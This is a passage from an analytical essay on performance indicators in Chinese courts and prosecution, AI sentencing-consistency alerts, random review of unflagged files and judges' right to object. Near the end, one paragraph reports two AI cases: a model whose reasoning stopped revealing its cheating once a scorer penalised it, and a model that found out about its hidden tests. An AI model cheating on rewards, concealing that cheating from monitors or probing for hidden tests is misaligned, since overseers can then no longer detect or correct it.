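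This is the closest China has come to dropping a metric. It is sensible on paper, because an inspector who opens a file can see things that a rate leaves out. But the consequences now depend on the inspection instead of the index, so prosecutors have a reason to produce files that inspectors like. The SPP also still publishes rates. It reported that prosecutors had answered 99.8 percent of complaints within seven days, at least procedurally, but a rate that close to 100 can hardly separate a good office from a bad one. The evidence here all comes from official announcements, which don't show whether prosecutors now decide cases differently.

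### Why the numbers come back

Fan Chuanming sees the courts' reforms as a cycle. Each time the SPC gives more power to the judges who hear the cases, its leaders begin to worry about losing control and bring back some form of management. This happened around 1999, around 2010 and again in 2023. The official reason for the latest round was that leaders had stopped supervising and quality had dropped. Several of the court managers interviewed disagreed, and one thought that both quality and speed had improved. Fan points out that the official argument holds only if judgments got worse, lack of supervision was the cause, and supervision by leaders would make them better.

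Even leaders who doubted all three would want information, and the other way to get it is to read judgments. Chinese court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, about 39 percent of the 36.2 million that the courts finished. This takes a lot of work, but it also gives the leaders influence over the outcome, which a statistic compiled afterward does not.

Outsiders could supply some of the information. Fan Chuanming notes that internal control loosened while courts were putting their judgments online, and tightened again from 2023, when publication became much more restricted. The two trends may be connected, though the argument rests on timing. Courts published nearly 11 million judgments and other rulings in 2025, 13.3 percent more than the year before but still less than a third of the number of cases they finished.

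Court presidents' careers are the other reason. One manager told Fan Chuanming that the person who cares most about the indicators is the president, whose promotion is closely tied to them. Fan Chuanming's article on court leaders adds that supervising cases is one way they divide the court's targets among its judges. The SPC can remove the bonus from an indicator, but it can't easily stop a president from caring about promotion. This may explain why judges chase figures even in courts where the rewards are tiny. In the court where the rewards of good and bad judges differed by about 1,000 yuan a year, colleagues also took turns receiving the honors.

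Fan Chuanming proposes weakening the link between assessing cases and assessing people, depending on the type of case. Where the law or the evidence is seriously in dispute, a reversal may be an ordinary disagreement between two courts, so it shouldn't count against the trial judge. Fan also proposes that supervisors collect less information, because holding it gives them power. Neither proposal has been tested.

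### Reading files that raised no alert

An AI consistency score needs checks of unflagged files more than a reversal rate does. If a judge changes a sentence to avoid an alert, the file will have no alert on it, and leaders who read only flagged files will miss that judge.

Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and the system flags 50. Ten of the flagged decisions are wrong, as are 76 of the other 950. The table compares three ways of choosing files to read, assuming a reviewer recognizes every mistake.

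| Files read | Mistakes found | Chance that a flagged file is read | Chance that an unflagged file is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 flagged files | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| The 50 flagged files and 50 others at random | about 14 | 100% | 5% |
| 100 files at random from all 1,000 | about 9 | 10% | 10% |

A reviewer who read only the flagged files would count ten mistakes, but the court made 86. Reading 50 random unflagged files as well would roughly correct the count. They would contain about four mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 8 percent among unflagged cases, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 16 percent. A sample of 400 would narrow that range to about 5 to 11 percent.

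Choosing all the files at random finds the fewest mistakes, but it is the only plan under which an alert doesn't make review more likely. Judges who have to explain themselves only when someone reads the file then have no reason to avoid an alert. A court that cares mainly about catching errors would read the flagged files first. A court that worries about conformity might accept finding five fewer mistakes per hundred files so that judges don't decide cases with the tolerance in mind.

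Chinese courts already have some of the procedures needed. In one city that Fan Chuanming studied, division heads must read at least 10 percent of the cases in the pool for random review. But they read the drafts before the court issues them, know which judge wrote each one, and have a stake in the court's figures. To measure how good the alerts are, the reader should come from outside the court and should not see the judge's name or the prediction, which could anchor the reader as it does the judge. The SPC called for random sampling in July 2024 and the SPP announced its inspection rules, but neither included results. The findings from these checks would be the most useful thing either body could publish.

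### Keeping one outcome unscored

An outcome stops being a useful check once people have a target for it. Several findings came from outcomes that had no stakes for the people involved, such as the profits of companies that Croatian courts had ruled against, or the treatment of women in Chinese trials on camera. The SPC might have learned something about which judgments people accept as fair from the rate at which losers pay without enforcement. But the court with the 1.42 target now sets each judge a figure for that rate, along with two others, and the SPC reported in March 2026 that the national rate had risen by 2.7 percentage points. The rise may be good news for creditors, but it is weaker evidence about the judgments than it would have been before.

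The best direct test of the idea comes from Google, which accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The reasoning remained a usable sign of cheating only where the scorer didn't see it. This was one small run at one company, but unlike the court reforms, it allows a comparison in which little else differed.

A hidden outcome also has to be one that the scored party can't discover, and GPT-5.6 Sol found out about its hidden tests. A judge couldn't discover a sample in advance if outsiders draw it after the judgments are final, as long as the sample changes every year and nobody attaches a bonus to it.

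### Private advice and the right to object

An alert shows a judge that similar cases ended differently, and it also flags the judge to superiors as out of line. Jia Yu (2024), in an article on digital courts, describes a design that deliberately combines these functions, with tools to help judges decide cases alongside continuous quality review and risk warnings.

Feedback can be separated from rankings and penalties. Better feedback helped the debt collectors even though hardly anything depended on it, but the experiment had no higher-stakes version for comparison. Chinese judges can also choose to consult sources of advice. By early 2026, the Supreme People's Court's case database held more than 5,300 model cases, and judges had sent about 920,000 questions to the court's online legal help service.

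A judge who has taken a bribe will ignore a private alert, since nobody else sees it. A court could limit the damage by showing superiors only each judge's average sentence and having outsiders read a random sample of case files. The sample would give a single sentence sold for a bribe some chance of being discovered.

A right to object is easy to grant, but it can easily be made worthless. Judges in Jiangxi were reluctant to use theirs against the appeal court, and in Kentucky the recommendation shifted decisions even though a judge could override it in two words.

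Objecting to an alert also takes time. Fan Chuanming cites a finding that judges failed to refer sensitive cases to their leaders, as the rules required, because the delay would hurt their closure rate. A judge with the same worry would probably accept a wrong alert to save time. The hours spent on an objection would therefore have to not count toward the time the judge is measured on, and someone other than the judge's superior would have to decide the objection.

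Objections could then improve the system as well as protect the judge. If twenty judges in the theft example contested their alerts and won, the developers would learn that the software needed a field for motive. But a judge who had already raised the sentence to 4.4 months would have no alert to contest, and the thief, not the judge, would have a reason to object. Litigants can sometimes object when a court ignores a precedent. Fan Chuanming cites a 2021 ruling in which the Liaoning high court treated failure to respond to a guiding case that a party had submitted as grounds for a retrial. A defendant would need to see a predicted sentence to challenge it in a similar way, and defense lawyers in Shanghai cannot see the predictions.
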